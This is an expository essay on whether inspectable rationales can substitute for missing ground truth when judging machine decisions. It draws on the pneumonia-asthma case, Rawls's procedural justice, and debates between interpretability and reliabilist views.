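# Why inspectable rationales matter for machine decisions whose correct outcomes are unknown in advance

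## Decisions that cannot be scored when they are made

Computer systems now make decisions about people's health, credit and employment, or advise the people who make them. People usually judge such a system by scoring its outputs against known answers, which are results independently established as correct, such as whether a tumour is malignant. Machine-learning papers call these answers ground truth. Some decisions have no known answer when someone must act on them, and some never get one. The person or system that must accept or reject such a decision, here called the checker, needs another basis for judging it. One possibility is the rationale, meaning the considerations offered for the decision in a form the checker can examine. Philosophers and engineers disagree about how far a rationale can substitute for the missing answer, and about what to do when the decision comes from a learned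 model whose workings nobody can follow.

Some machine decisions can be checked against a later outcome, but others can't. If an image classifier labels a mole as cancerous, a doctor can take a sample and have a laboratory test whether the label is right. When a bank's model refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, because she never receives the money. A hiring system might rank one applicant out of two hundred as the best candidate. Even if the company hires him and he does well, that doesn't show he was the best choice. A rejected applicant might have done better, and the hiring committee may never have agreed on what "best" meant.

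### Outputs that someone can check

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, uses cases like these to divide AI outputs into verifiable and non-verifiable ones. An output is verifiable if someone can check it without relying on the system that produced it. The check may come from a third party, such as the laboratory with its biopsy, or from the result of a game, since a chess program's moves are good if they win. Non-verifiable outputs include what Robbins calls ideals, where a system picks out the best of something or labels a person a good candidate, as well as generated text and images. A reader can check the claims in a generated text one by one, but on Robbins's account no check could show the text itself to be the correct one, because a text succeeds by serving the purpose of whoever asked for it.

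He gives the example of his daughter. When she says she has cleaned her room, he can go and look, or he can rely on her record of answering that question truthfully. When she says school was great, he has nothing to look at, so he asks what made it great. Someone checking a machine's decision can likewise look at the result, rely on the machine's record, or ask for reasons, though the record exists only because someone checked earlier results.

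The best-known example from games is a move in Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, then one of the strongest professionals in the world, and won four. Almost every commentator said that no human would play its 37th move in the second game. The move is often quoted as having a probability of 1 in 10,000. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) traces this figure to one component of the program, a network trained on about 30 million moves by strong human players to predict what such a player would do next. The figure therefore measures how unusual the move was. AlphaGo judged how good it was using another network, which scored board positions by the prospect of winning, and a search through possible continuations. In Robbins's view, the rest of the game proved the move right.

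But winning is a rough check on a single move. Robbins writes that a game output counts as correct exactly when the game ends in a win. By that test, every move AlphaGo made in the game it lost was a mistake, and a blunder that the opponent failed to punish was correct. Elsewhere in the paper, he says more cautiously that a win lets us "somewhat" evaluate a move. A run of wins does show that the program as a whole plays well.

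A classifier's labels for moles are also harder to check than they seem. A doctor will biopsy a mole that the classifier flags but has little reason to cut out one that it clears. Outside a trial in which doctors biopsy every mole, the cancers that the classifier misses stay hidden, at least for a while. Whether an output can be verified depends on the checks that people carry out, as well as on the kind of question.

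### Five reasons why the right outcome is unknown

Robbins's non-verifiable class holds together outputs that resist checking for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Some decisions have to be made long before anyone can check whether they were right. Suppose a model recommends the height of a harbour wall from a forecast of sea level in 2060. Anyone with a tide gauge can check the forecast in 2060, but the engineers have to build the wall now.

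The outcome may also be known only for the option someone chose. In the standard example, a bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. Its repayment records therefore cover only the applicants it approved.

People may disagree about the standard for judging a decision. Robbins points to academic hiring, where some committee members give weight to a candidate's h-index (a number based on how often other researchers cite the candidate's papers) and others would rather read a writing sample. Even with data on the appointee's whole career, they could still disagree about whether the appointment was right.

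Some decisions are made under conditions with no precedent, and even a long record of past answers comes from different conditions. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket. Engineers had reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4 and had passed its tests for the new rocket. The software converted a 64-bit number for the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 had different flight dynamics, and the number overflowed. The rocket went off course, began to break up and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Durán adds that formal verification, a mathematical check of the code against its specification, would have caught the fault. Examining the software would have revealed a problem that its good record did not, although it helps that people had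 written the code and could read it.

Finally, a correct answer may exist that the checker cannot work out. Go has fixed rules and no element of chance, so a complete search of the possible continuations would in principle find the best move in any position. But Dean calculates that a game of around 150 moves, with around 250 choices at each, gives a tree of roughly 10^360 positions, while the observable universe contains an estimated 10^80 atoms. A complete search is therefore infeasible, and nobody knows whether move 37 was the best one available.

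A single decision can be hard to score for several of these reasons at once. The hiring committee disagrees about the standard, and it also never sees how the rejected candidates would have done. Disagreement about the standard differs from the other reasons because there is no correct answer to find until people agree on what would count as correct. In the other cases a correct answer exists, even if, for the refused loan, it concerns something that never happened, and time, better data or a more able checker might help find it.

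### Why a model's weights do not reveal its reasons

If the checker cannot know the outcome, they might examine how the system reached its decision. This is easy when the system follows a short set of hand-written rules. Robbins describes a toy loan program that approves anyone who earns more than 5,000 euros a month, approves anyone else who earns more than 3,000 and has no debt, and refuses everyone else. A clerk can see why the program refuses an applicant who earns 4,000 and owes money on a car: the salary is below 5,000, and the debt rules out the other route to approval. The clerk can also see that paying off the car would change the result, and can object that the rule is a bad one, for instance because it treats a debt of 50 euros like a debt of 50,000.

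Developers use learned models when they cannot write the rules themselves. Robbins's example is handwritten digits, which most people read easily but nobody can define. Developers choose the model's general form, often a neural network, which is a stack of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the result to the next layer. Training runs the network on many past examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the recorded answers.

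Suppose a network of this kind gives a loan applicant a score of 0.43 and the bank approves at 0.5. An engineer can print out every weight and repeat every multiplication that led to 0.43. She then knows exactly what the system computed, but she still can't say why it refused this applicant and approved another. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) gives two causes. There are too many operations for anyone to survey, and they are sub-symbolic, meaning that a single multiplication doesn't stand for anything a person could assess, such as income or debt. One consequence is unforeseen errors. Buijsman cites Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway.

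Philosophers call this condition epistemic opacity, and the idea predates current models. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines it for computational science. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all the elements of the process that bear on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque to her if a being of her kind could never know them all. Opacity is therefore relative to a person and a time. Humphreys compares a mathematical proof, in which one reader needs to see a step that another skips as trivial. The definition also covers systems that do not learn. The simulations he had in mind ran on code that people had written, and they were opaque because the computer went through too many steps too fast.

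Slowing a neural network down would not make it transparent, since an engineer can study a printout of one for as long as she wants and still not understand it. In an earlier book, *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys argued that the need for speed was the root of opacity in computational science, and that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed until a person could examine each step. Durán quotes this passage. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book also recognised opacity where no explicit algorithm links inputs to outputs, which describes neural networks better. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that Humphreys's definition is too narrow even for simulations, and Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity does not arise from the observer's limitations. Buijsman's emphasis is more useful for judging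 decisions, because it treats a system as opaque when people cannot follow its steps well enough to say why it gave one output rather than another.

Opacity alone has seldom stopped people from using a method. Physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations, which compute by repeated random sampling, even though they were inscrutable in practice, as a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out. A clinic can ignore its classifier's weights if it has many biopsy results to check the classifier against, but a bank or a hiring committee has no comparable results when it makes a decision.

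### Explanation, justification and faithfulness

People may want a rationale to explain a decision or to justify it. An explanation describes what led to the decision, while a justification argues that the decision was right, or at least acceptable. "The applicant's postcode lowered the score" explains a refusal, but few people would accept it as a justification, since a postcode can stand in for race. "With debts of this size she could not have met the repayments" might well justify the refusal, even if debt had nothing to do with the model's output. Buijsman also distinguishes two senses of justification. Epistemic justification concerns whether someone has good grounds to believe an output, and normative justification concerns whether it is acceptable to use the system for the decision. A bank could have good grounds to believe that an applicant will default and still do wrong by refusing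 her because of where she lives.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale matches what produced the decision. A rationale that cites debt is unfaithful if the decision was based on a postcode, however sensible the explanation sounds. A faithful rationale may reveal a terrible decision, which is much of why it is useful to someone checking the decision.

How far a checker can rely on a rationale to be faithful depends on where it comes from. An interpretable model is simple or structured enough that its own workings serve as the rationale. The toy loan program is one, and so is a small decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no tests), even if an algorithm learned the branches from data. The trace of such a model's decision is the decision itself, so there is hardly any question of whether it is faithful. Robbins holds that this remains true of a realistic loan program with many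 more if-then statements, though a clerk who had to read ten thousand of them might not understand the decision much better.

A post hoc explanation, by contrast, is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, score each input variable by its importance to a particular output, so a refused applicant might see her debt at the top of a list and her income further down. Because the list comes from a separate computation, it may not match how the model reached the refusal, and Robbins doubts that anyone can tell whether it does.

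### When the method has to carry the weight

*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) distinguishes perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice by whether there is an independent standard for the right result and, if there is, whether any procedure is sure to meet it.

In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for the right result and a procedure guaranteed to meet it. If several people want equal shares of a cake, one of them can cut it and take the last piece. He cuts equally because that secures him the largest piece he can get. Rawls thinks such cases are rare when much is at stake. His example of imperfect procedural justice is a criminal trial. The right result is to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but no rules of evidence guarantee this, and a court can convict an innocent person even when everyone involved behaves properly. The mole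 classifier is also a case of imperfect procedural justice, because the biopsy provides an independent standard but the classifier is not guaranteed to meet it.

Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for judging results. A fair procedure makes its result fair, whatever the result is. For example, if people freely enter a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the final distribution of money is fair. Rawls adds that the procedure must actually be carried out. Almost any distribution of the same money could have come from fair bets, so that possibility alone doesn't make a distribution fair.

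This is why the method of deciding matters more when there is no independent standard of correctness. In the clinic, the method is a means to an end. If another classifier got more moles right with no added drawbacks, the clinic would have good reason to switch and need not care how the new one works. Without such a standard, two methods cannot be compared by score. People can still assess how the decision was made, including which considerations counted, who chose them and whether they counted equally for everyone. Robbins makes a similar point about hiring, where the considerations themselves are being evaluated. Rawls's condition also makes faithfulness matter in a way it does not for the mole. A post hoc account of how a fair process could have picked this candidate does not show that one did, just as showing that fair bets could have produced this pile of cash does not show that they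 did.

The analogy has limits. The absence of a standard does not make a procedure fair, and committees disagree about procedures as readily as they do about people. Also, most of the reasons an outcome is unknown do not remove the independent standard for judging the decision. A refused loan applicant either would have repaid or would not have, so as far as repayment goes, lending remains a matter of imperfect procedural justice, even though nobody learns the right answer. Buijsman thinks defenders of accurate but opaque systems are appealing to this kind of justice, though he notes that none of them puts it that way. On his reading, a procedure is just if it leads to the right result often enough, and individual decisions are justified because they come from that procedure. This argument works only if someone knows how often the procedure gets the right result.

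Philosophers and engineers have taken five main positions on what a checker should ask for when the answer is missing:

- Checkers need rationales because nobody can write down in advance everything they want from a system, and inspecting its reasons is a way to notice what the stated goal left out.
- Demonstrated reliability is enough, a position that draws on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a process that usually yields true beliefs produced it.
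- Institutions owe reasons to the people whom their decisions affect, however accurate the system behind those decisions may be.
- Opaque models should not make decisions that need reasons, because an explanation added afterwards cannot supply them.
- Developers should train and judge systems on their reasoning steps instead of their final results alone, so that a checker has something to assess even when the result is beyond checking.

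## The view that rationales are needed because goals are incompletely specified

Developers usually train and test a model on one measure, such as how accurately it predicts which borrowers will repay, but its users want other things from it as well. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, base their case for rationales on this difference.

A carmaker that wants a safe driving system cannot list every test that a safe car would have to pass, and a bank that wants a fair credit model cannot list every variable that might make the model discriminatory. Training rewards and test scores reflect only the criteria that developers have written down, so a model can do well on both and still treat people unfairly. If the model can explain its reasoning, a person can check it against criteria that nobody managed to write down, and may object to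 a reason she would never have thought to forbid in advance.

Doshi-Velez and Kim call this gap *incompleteness* in how people have formalised the problem. They give five examples. A scientist wants knowledge but cannot fully define it for a computer. Engineers cannot test a complex system against every situation it might meet. A lender's idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode, or may leave out a bias that nobody has yet considered. A clinical system may aim to lower cholesterol and ignore whether patients will keep taking the drug. Two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict in ways that someone has to settle case by case. Explanations, on their account, are one of several ways to make the effects of such gaps visible.

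### Incompleteness and uncertainty

Incompleteness is different from ordinary uncertainty. When a defence system combines several sensor readings to estimate a missile's position, the estimate may be wrong, but engineers can calculate the likely size of the error and allow for it. They cannot do this for a consideration that nobody included in the system's goals.

So a system does not need to give reasons merely because the correct answer is unknown. Nobody knows exactly where the missile is, but an explanation would add little to a well-calculated margin of error. An explanation would help the hiring committee more, because its members have not agreed on what the system should look for. A problem can also be incompletely specified when the correct answers are available. A clinic might biopsy every mole its classifier labels, and so learn whether each label was right, without anyone thinking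 to ask whether the classifier works as well on dark skin.

Doshi-Velez and Kim say that a system needs no explanation if its mistakes have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust it even though it is imperfect. Their examples are ad servers, the sorting of mail by postal code and aircraft collision avoidance. Mistakes in collision avoidance can kill people, so it must meet the second condition. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore accept that a good enough record can replace an explanation even when lives are at stake. But the record has to come from real use, and a decision that nobody can score later adds nothing to it.

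They also concede that researchers on fairness and privacy have formalised some of their criteria and made progress without interpretability. The need for rationales therefore shrinks as people get better at stating what they want.

### Lipton's analysis of the demand for interpretability

Lipton (2016) had reached a similar diagnosis a year earlier in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* by asking why people request interpretations. The usual scores require only a model's predictions and the known answers. People who have those scores and still want an interpretation must want something the scores don't measure. Lipton traces the demand to a mismatch between the training objective, which is normally to predict well on held-out data, and the consequences that matter once the model is in use.

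Some of the mismatch arises because goals are hard to express as a number. A hiring algorithm should account for productivity, ethics and the law, but developers typically cannot optimise for ethics or legality directly. The rest arises because conditions change. Shoppers' preferences shift, and using a model can change the conditions it was trained on. A crime forecast that sends more police to one neighbourhood may be accurate and still help perpetuate a cycle of over-policing.

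Lipton's main complaint is that people use "interpretability" to mean several different things. They ask for it because they want to trust a model, find causes, know whether the model will work under new conditions, get useful information from it, or check that it is fair. They also disagree about which models have it. They variously test whether a person could work through the whole model in a reasonable time, whether each part has an intuitive meaning, or whether anyone understands how the training algorithm behaves. Many people also use the word for post hoc explanations, which need not show how the model works.

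People who check machine decisions need different kinds of interpretability, which is a problem for any general claim that they need interpretable systems. A doctor looking for a second opinion may be content with a few similar past cases, even if these don't show how the model works. Someone guarding against discrimination has to know which considerations affected the decision. Lipton asks authors to say which kind of interpretability they mean and to show that their method achieves it.

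He also suggests writing objectives and performance measures that capture more of what people want. He expects this to help with some problems. For others, such as fairness, people struggle to define success, and he doubts that a different kind of machine learning would remove that difficulty.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example in this debate, which comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died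 as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The researchers also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

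The model's good test score did not reveal this problem. Researchers normally test a model on patients held back from the same records, and the asthmatics among those patients had received the same intensive care. A model therefore scored better if it rated them as low risk, and correcting it would probably have lowered its score. The model predicted who would die given the care that hospitals usually provided, but the hospital needed to know who would be safe at home. The records contained little evidence about that for asthmatics, because doctors had seldom sent them home. Outside medicine, too, test data often share the misleading correlations of the training data, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out for image models, and average accuracy then overstates how well a model will do elsewhere.

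The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma pattern, such as deleting the variable or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could change its weight on asthma by hand.

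Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a more accurate kind of readable model. It held 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died, and described each with 46 variables. Their model, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, calculates a risk score as a sum:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve or table learned from the data, and a person can view it as a graph. The model had 46 for single variables and 10 for pairs. It converts the total into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). A baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10 per cent risk of death. Being 86 adds about 0.35, which on its own would raise the risk to nearly 14 per cent.

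The model reached an AUC of 0.857 on 4,352 test patients, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which are opaque. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract on the same work, reports that the model performed as well as the best of the 1990s neural networks. Its asthma graph again showed asthma appearing to lower the risk, and an expert could set that term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, perhaps because these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. The original study had missed both effects. The heart-rate graph had an odd shape because the records contained no rates between 40 and 120. Someone had apparently coded every normal rate as zero.

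The asthma case is weaker evidence against opaque models than it first appears. By Caruana and colleagues' account, the researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern because the rules had learned it. They could have tested this by giving a network the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without. But only someone who already suspected asthma would have thought to run that test, whereas a readable model shows the pattern even to people who don't suspect it. It also helped that there were only 56 graphs to read. The same paper describes a hospital readmission model with more than 4,000 terms, for which the researchers examined only the six largest contributions for each of three patients. A term like asthma could easily go unread in a model of that size.

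### Whether a checker can recognise a bad reason

Anyone with medical training could object to the asthma rule without knowing whether a particular patient would live, because they only had to know that a lung disease does not protect people from pneumonia. Under the incompleteness argument, then, someone checking a rationale doesn't need to know the right answer, but they do need to know something about which considerations are acceptable.

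Even within the pneumonia model, that knowledge covers only some of the patterns. Physicians reject the asthma pattern at once, but Caruana and colleagues were only suspicious of the patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease, and wanted further investigation before removing them. The graph for age, which jumps at 67 and again at 86, was even harder to judge. Retirement might explain the first jump, through changes in insurance or activity. The second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it may be an artefact of the model. The graph alone does not show which of these explanations is correct.

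A reader can also reject a good reason. In Lipton's example of a model that predicts flu, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity. A reader who sees vaccination appear to raise the risk might reject a sound model because she mistakes a correlation for a causal claim.

Repairing a model takes more knowledge than finding the fault. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) removes the effect of asthma from a pneumonia model, so that asthmatics get an average risk, and calls this a conservative edit because one might argue that their risk should be higher. The hospital records cannot show how much higher it should be. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes another option, adding a variable closely correlated with asthma and retraining, in the hope that the model will separate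 the two effects. This works only if somebody recorded such a variable.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) shows why better explanations would not remove the need for this knowledge. It discusses neural networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained in 2021 to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images but lost about half their performance at new hospitals. They relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an image, because the infected and healthy patients' X-rays came from different sources. Maps of the influential regions correctly showed what the networks relied on, but highlighted the markers in the same way as cloudy lung tissue. A person had to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for to tell that the markers were irrelevant.

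Oh and Jin next consider a harder case, in which sick patients lie differently on the X-ray table in every hospital anyone can test. A model that relies on posture will then make the same predictions as one that relies on signs of disease, and no test on those patients can distinguish the two. An image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish them, but someone has to suspect posture before arranging for such an image. Oh and Jin are writing about scientific discovery, and they use the case to argue against treating a faithful explanation as a finding about the world. For someone checking a model, the case also supports Doshi-Velez and Kim, because the two models have identical records and an explanation that mentions posture may be the only thing that leads the checker to suspect it.

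Automated methods have not removed the need for an informed reader. *UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers for misleading cues by looking at examples where the cue is present but the correct label contradicts it, so it requires known correct labels. Other methods look for unusual reasoning inside a model, but *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that such reasoning can be clinically valid, so experts often have to inspect it.

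Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021) partly address the difficulty in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*. They argue that inspection lets people find flaws they were not looking for, whereas anyone who monitors performance must generally decide in advance what data to collect. They also admit that people tend to see what they expect. Researchers had used certain maps of influential image regions for some time before others found that several methods produced similar maps for a trained network and a random one. Kim and Doshi-Velez attribute the delay partly to the maps looking right. They add that all their methods, including inspection, presume some definition of fairness or safety, which the public and its representatives should supply. This is hard to reconcile with their 2017 argument that people need explanations because nobody can complete such definitions. The two arguments are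 consistent only if a rough definition is enough for a person to recognise a violation.

A language model might supply the background knowledge that a checker lacks. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024), GPT-4 read graphs from a pneumonia model and pointed out surprising patterns. Liu and Yang (2026) tested the idea more strictly in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made 24 flawed copies, some with a risk factor reversed so that, for example, old age lowered the predicted risk. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times, seeing only the model's predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs on the flawed copies, and all three misses involved the smallest reversal.

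It was much worse at telling real problems from harmless oddities. Of its 1,089 checkable reports, 60 per cent failed the check that Liu and Yang had set in advance, mostly because they described small effects that really were in the model. It also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unaltered models, but only 11 per cent of these held in later patients, compared with 6 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of variables.

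Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program that looked for the same three kinds of flaw using a list of established risk factors, and it found all 24. When people can list the acceptable considerations, a program can check them and nobody has to read the model's reasons. Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument concerns considerations that people would recognise as bad but could not have listed beforehand. The stroke experiment did not test whether such considerations can be recognised, because the prompt specified which kinds of problem GPT-6 Astra should report.

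The members of the hiring committee could not even agree on such a list. If a rationale cited a candidate's h-index, they could see what they disagree about, which a bare ranking would hide, but they would still have to decide how much the h-index should count.

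## The view that demonstrated reliability is enough

Several philosophers argue that if an opaque model has proved reliable at a task, its users have good grounds to believe its outputs. They think people should treat such models the way doctors treat some drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies a patient's mood. They use both drugs because patients who take them do better. These philosophers also argue that insisting on a rationale may do harm, because it may rule out the most accurate systems.

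The argument draws on reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. A reliabilist would say that someone who sees a door in good light is justified in believing it is there as long as her eyesight is reliable, even if she doesn't know that it is and knows nothing about optics. But a theory meant to guide people who use computers must ask them for reasons to think the process is reliable, as Schmidt and Blatt (2026) point out in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*. The dispute is over what those reasons can be when nobody can score the outputs.

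### Treatments that worked before anyone could explain them

The philosopher Alex John London defends this view in medicine. According to Buijsman, London holds that doctors should not put explainability before accuracy in fields where they know little about the underlying causes. A less accurate system leaves some patients undiagnosed and sends others for tests they don't need.

Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they know nearly all the relevant factors. Doctors seldom know that much, and they have acted on plausible theories that were wrong. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Researchers also hoped that large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin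 A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped one trial early because people taking the supplements were developing more cancer, and dying more often, than the control group. An informed person could have examined the rationale for either treatment and accepted it.

Doctors are also not good judges of their own predictions. London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their skill at prediction and undervalue actuarial methods, which calculate a patient's risk from statistics on past patients.

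Supporters of this view also have an answer to the asthma case. The pneumonia model was accurate for patients who received the usual care, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide whom to send home, which nobody had tested. Regulators approve drugs for particular conditions, and they could likewise approve models for particular tasks after trials comparing them with current practice. A readable model might even encourage the mistake if a doctor read a correlation on a graph as a cause.

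But doctors would have to act on the model's advice during the trial. If a hospital ran the pneumonia model in the background while doctors kept sending asthmatics to intensive care, the model would still look right. The fault would appear only when the hospital sent asthmatics home and some of them died. Someone who read the rule could find the fault without putting a patient at risk.

These medical examples all depend on observed outcomes. Patients on aspirin reported less pain, and researchers counted cancers and deaths in the trials. The hiring committee cannot run a comparable trial because its members disagree about what it should measure. Still, the failed treatments are a reason for caution about relying on rationales instead. If plausible rationales often proved false when doctors could test them, they are probably no more reliable where nobody can. This caution applies mainly to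 rationales about causes. A checker who learns that a loan model relied on a postcode can object without a theory of why people default.

### Krishnan's answers to three problems

Another philosopher, Maya Krishnan, argues that other means can provide what people hope to gain from interpretability. Buijsman describes her answers to three problems.

One problem is justification, because people may think they need to understand a model before they can be justified in believing it. Krishnan gives the reliabilist reply that a sufficiently reliable process is enough. Another problem is discrimination, which people might hope to detect by reading a model's reasons. She answers that they can find bias by comparing outcomes across groups, and that developers have ways to correct it without making the model explainable. The remaining problem is how to reconcile a person's judgement with a model's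 output when the two conflict. Krishnan suggests that knowing which features the model considered is enough.

The reply about justification works only if someone has established that the process is reliable, so it helps little with decisions that nobody can score as right or wrong.

Her reply about discrimination still partly holds. A bank can use a fairness measure that compares approval rates without knowing who would have repaid. It might find, for example, that it approves 60 of every 100 applicants from one district and 40 of every 100 from another. But whether that gap is unfair may depend on how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, which the bank doesn't know. For the same reason, it can't use fairness measures that compare error rates. Someone also has to choose which groups to compare, so a bias nobody has thought of can go unnoticed.

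Krishnan's suggestion about conflicting judgements does not require known answers. A doctor who knows that a model never received a patient's allergy record has a good reason to trust her own judgement about a drug. Buijsman doubts that this is enough, because in experiments, showing people how important each feature was to an output improved their decisions little or not at all. But importance scores are a different kind of information from knowing what a model never received. Krishnan's answer is weaker when the doctor and the model have the same information and still disagree. If there were a record of past cases, the doctor could defer to whichever of them is right more often. Otherwise, she can only compare the grounds for each judgement, and the model's grounds are hidden.

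### Computational reliabilism

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend a version of reliabilism for computers, which Durán and Nico Formanek first developed for simulations. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. On their account, medical staff are justified in trusting a dose because a reliable algorithm produced it, and the staff don't need to know how.

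The theory's formal statement compares two systems that have both produced good results so far, one because it is reliable and the other by luck:

P(next results are trustworthy | the system is reliable) > P(next results are trustworthy | the earlier results came from an unreliable system by luck)

The two systems may have identical records, so a checker needs further evidence to tell them apart. Durán and Formanek proposed four kinds. Developers can compare a program's results with known solutions and experimental data. They can vary the model's assumptions to see whether a result reflects something real or comes from, say, a poor simplification. They can look at how well similar methods have worked before. They can also draw on the judgement of experts.

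Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot justify trust in an opaque program. Suppose a second program produces a map showing which parts of a mole led a classifier to call it cancerous. Anyone checking the diagnosis now needs a reason to believe the map, and nobody can follow every step of the second program either. This is a serious problem for post hoc explanations but not for interpretable models, which need no second program.

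They are less opposed to transparency than this argument suggests. They say that their theory does not require transparency, but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an opaque algorithm is reliable, and propose adding it to the list of indicators. They do not explain how transparency and their theory would work together.

### Durán's indicators of reliability

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the theory to machine learning. He treats reliability as a propensity, meaning a tendency to give correct outputs across an appropriate range of cases, including ones that have not yet come up, whereas a success rate describes only past cases. A well-made thermometer is reliable before anyone has used it, and a badly made one may give a few correct readings by chance.

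Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so a checker has to look for signs of it. Durán calls these signs reliability indicators and sorts them into three groups.

**Technical performance** includes accuracy and error rates, how developers collected their data and tested the system, how well it works when conditions change, and the history of similar programs. Durán's example of failure is Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses because of software faults. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, the error messages were cryptic, and the machine had no backup mechanism to stop it when the software failed. An inspector could have found all three weaknesses before the machine injured anyone.

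**Scientific practice** concerns how well developers have built existing knowledge into the system. Durán discusses BenevolentAI, a drug-search system that researchers used to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. The system drew on medical papers and stored the relations between diseases, genes and drugs in a knowledge graph. Durán compares it with an imaginary version that suggests a drug from patterns in data alone. He argues that researchers would have less reason to believe that version until they had related its suggestion to what they knew about the disease and run some clinical trials.

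Expertise also belongs to this group, and it can make a system reliable in only one place. According to Durán, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched the local doctors' best judgement. This mismatch is a warning sign, but it does not prove that the local doctors were right.

Durán uses the term "social construction of reliability" for the process in which researchers and others debate a system's outputs, try to replicate them and decide which errors they can tolerate. After the baricitinib proposal, other researchers warned that the drug might weaken patients' defences against other viruses, especially in people with immune deficiencies. The team behind the proposal largely accepted the concern, which limited when anyone should rely on the output.

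No single indicator guarantees reliability, and Durán expects each one's importance to vary from case to case. He admits that he has no complete answer to how people should weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict. If a bank's model passed every technical test but worried its economists, the bank would have to decide for itself how much weight to give the tests and the economists' concerns.

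### What the indicators require a checker to know

Durán's strongest example of a high score without reliability is a face classifier. In 2016, the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. The network reached an AUC of 0.954. An AUC is not the share of correct labels, though Durán takes this one to mean that the network classified about 95 per cent of faces correctly. To check that the network was not just fitting noise, Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, and its accuracy dropped to 48 per cent, about what guessing would give.

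A study that used a classifier to identify criminals from their faces concluded that law-abiding people's faces resemble one another more than criminals' faces do. Durán rejects the classifier despite its high score because laws and social conditions determine who counts as a criminal, and the classifier had no connection to any established research on crime. Its score therefore did not justify inferring from a person's face that they were a criminal.

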